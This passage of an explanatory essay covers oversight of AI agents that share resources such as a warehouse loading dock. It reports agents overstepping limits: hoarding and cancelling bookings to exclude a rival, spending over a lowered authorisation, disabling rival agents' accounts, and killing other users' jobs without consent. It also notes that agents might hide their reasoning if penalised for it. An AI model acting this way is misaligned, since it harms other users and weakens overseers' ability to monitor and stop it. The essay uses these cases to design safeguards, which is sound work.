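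An open-ended task, such as cutting the haulier's delivery costs this quarter, is much harder to monitor. The agent might renegotiate contracts, drop a supplier or move to another warehouse, and nobody can list every acceptable step in advance. A narrow plan would set off constant false alarms, but a plan broad enough to avoid them would permit almost anything. Drone operators face a similar choice over how large to make a block of airspace, but they can measure how far a drone tends to drift.

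An agent can also use permitted actions for a purpose nobody intended. For example, the furniture company's agent might book dock 4 for every morning of a month to keep the food supplier out, then cancel each slot the night before. Reid and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning that agents write out as they work, but warn that penalising agents in training for what it reveals would push them towards less visible methods.

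A deposit may work better, because it makes hoarding expensive without requiring anyone to prove intent. Chan and colleagues list payments held by a third party as one of the "commitment devices" agents could use to make their promises credible.

### Who watches, whom to warn and who can stop an agent

The warehouse can see what an agent does to its calendar but not what the agent's user asked for. The agent's provider may see the instructions and the reasoning, but not the food supplier's missed delivery. Like a drone provider, it also has a conflict of interest, because it would be reporting on its own customers. Each should therefore monitor the part it can see. Reid and colleagues propose that companies sign their own records and keep them in a form that others can combine after an incident.

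Even the limits on an agent can go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. A version number on the authorisation would prevent this if the seller's system checked it at the moment of purchase. Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before large transactions become final.

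Warnings should go to the people who can act on them, such as the next company due at the dock, the agent's user and its provider. Chan and colleagues caution that people ignore alerts that are too frequent or too complicated. They also want organisations that deal with an agent to be able to report incidents. This would help most with agents that run on a user's own machine, where no provider monitors them. Other agents may not report incidents reliably. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop a misbehaving group in a recent case.

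The warehouse can block an agent from its calendar, but the agent can keep working elsewhere. An agent that handed over a task through Agent2Agent can ask to cancel it, though Google Cloud's reference qualifies this with "if supported". The provider can shut down an agent that runs on its servers, so the provider needs a contact who answers at any hour.

Rival agents should not have this power. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, but the affected users had not agreed to the trade-off. UTM has a better rule, under which a provider can warn others about a stray drone but can't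 steer their drones.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done, such as when it has reserved a loading dock for a lorry that is no longer coming. A drone that loses contact may follow a preprogrammed route home. The equivalent for an agent is a booking that lapses unless the agent renews it, which frees the dock even if the agent has crashed.

### What declared plans cost

A declared plan reveals what a company intends to do. Anyone who can read dock 4's bookings can work out how often the food supplier delivers, and perhaps how well its products are selling. The warehouse can prevent most of this by showing other companies only which times are taken. Plans to buy shares or change prices are far more sensitive, because rivals can profit from them before the agent acts.

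Coordination also takes time and computing power. In one run of 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios, separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another processed about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or about 46 million per scenario. The version check takes almost no time or computing power, but an agent has to think again each time the calendar rejects its request.

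This gives an advantage to large companies, which can afford faster models and know their schedules further ahead. An entry test costs about the same for a haulier with two lorries as for one with two thousand, so the smaller company may have to buy its agent from a big provider. The warehouse could limit how many slots each company books, if agent IDs link each company's agents. Deposits discourage hoarding but are hardest on businesses with little cash.

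Declaring plans is worth the extra work only where a clash would be expensive and hard to undo. An agent that is comparing delivery prices or still choosing between docks doesn't need to declare anything. If the warehouse can fix most problems by moving a lorry to the next door, a calendar that rejects double bookings may be enough.
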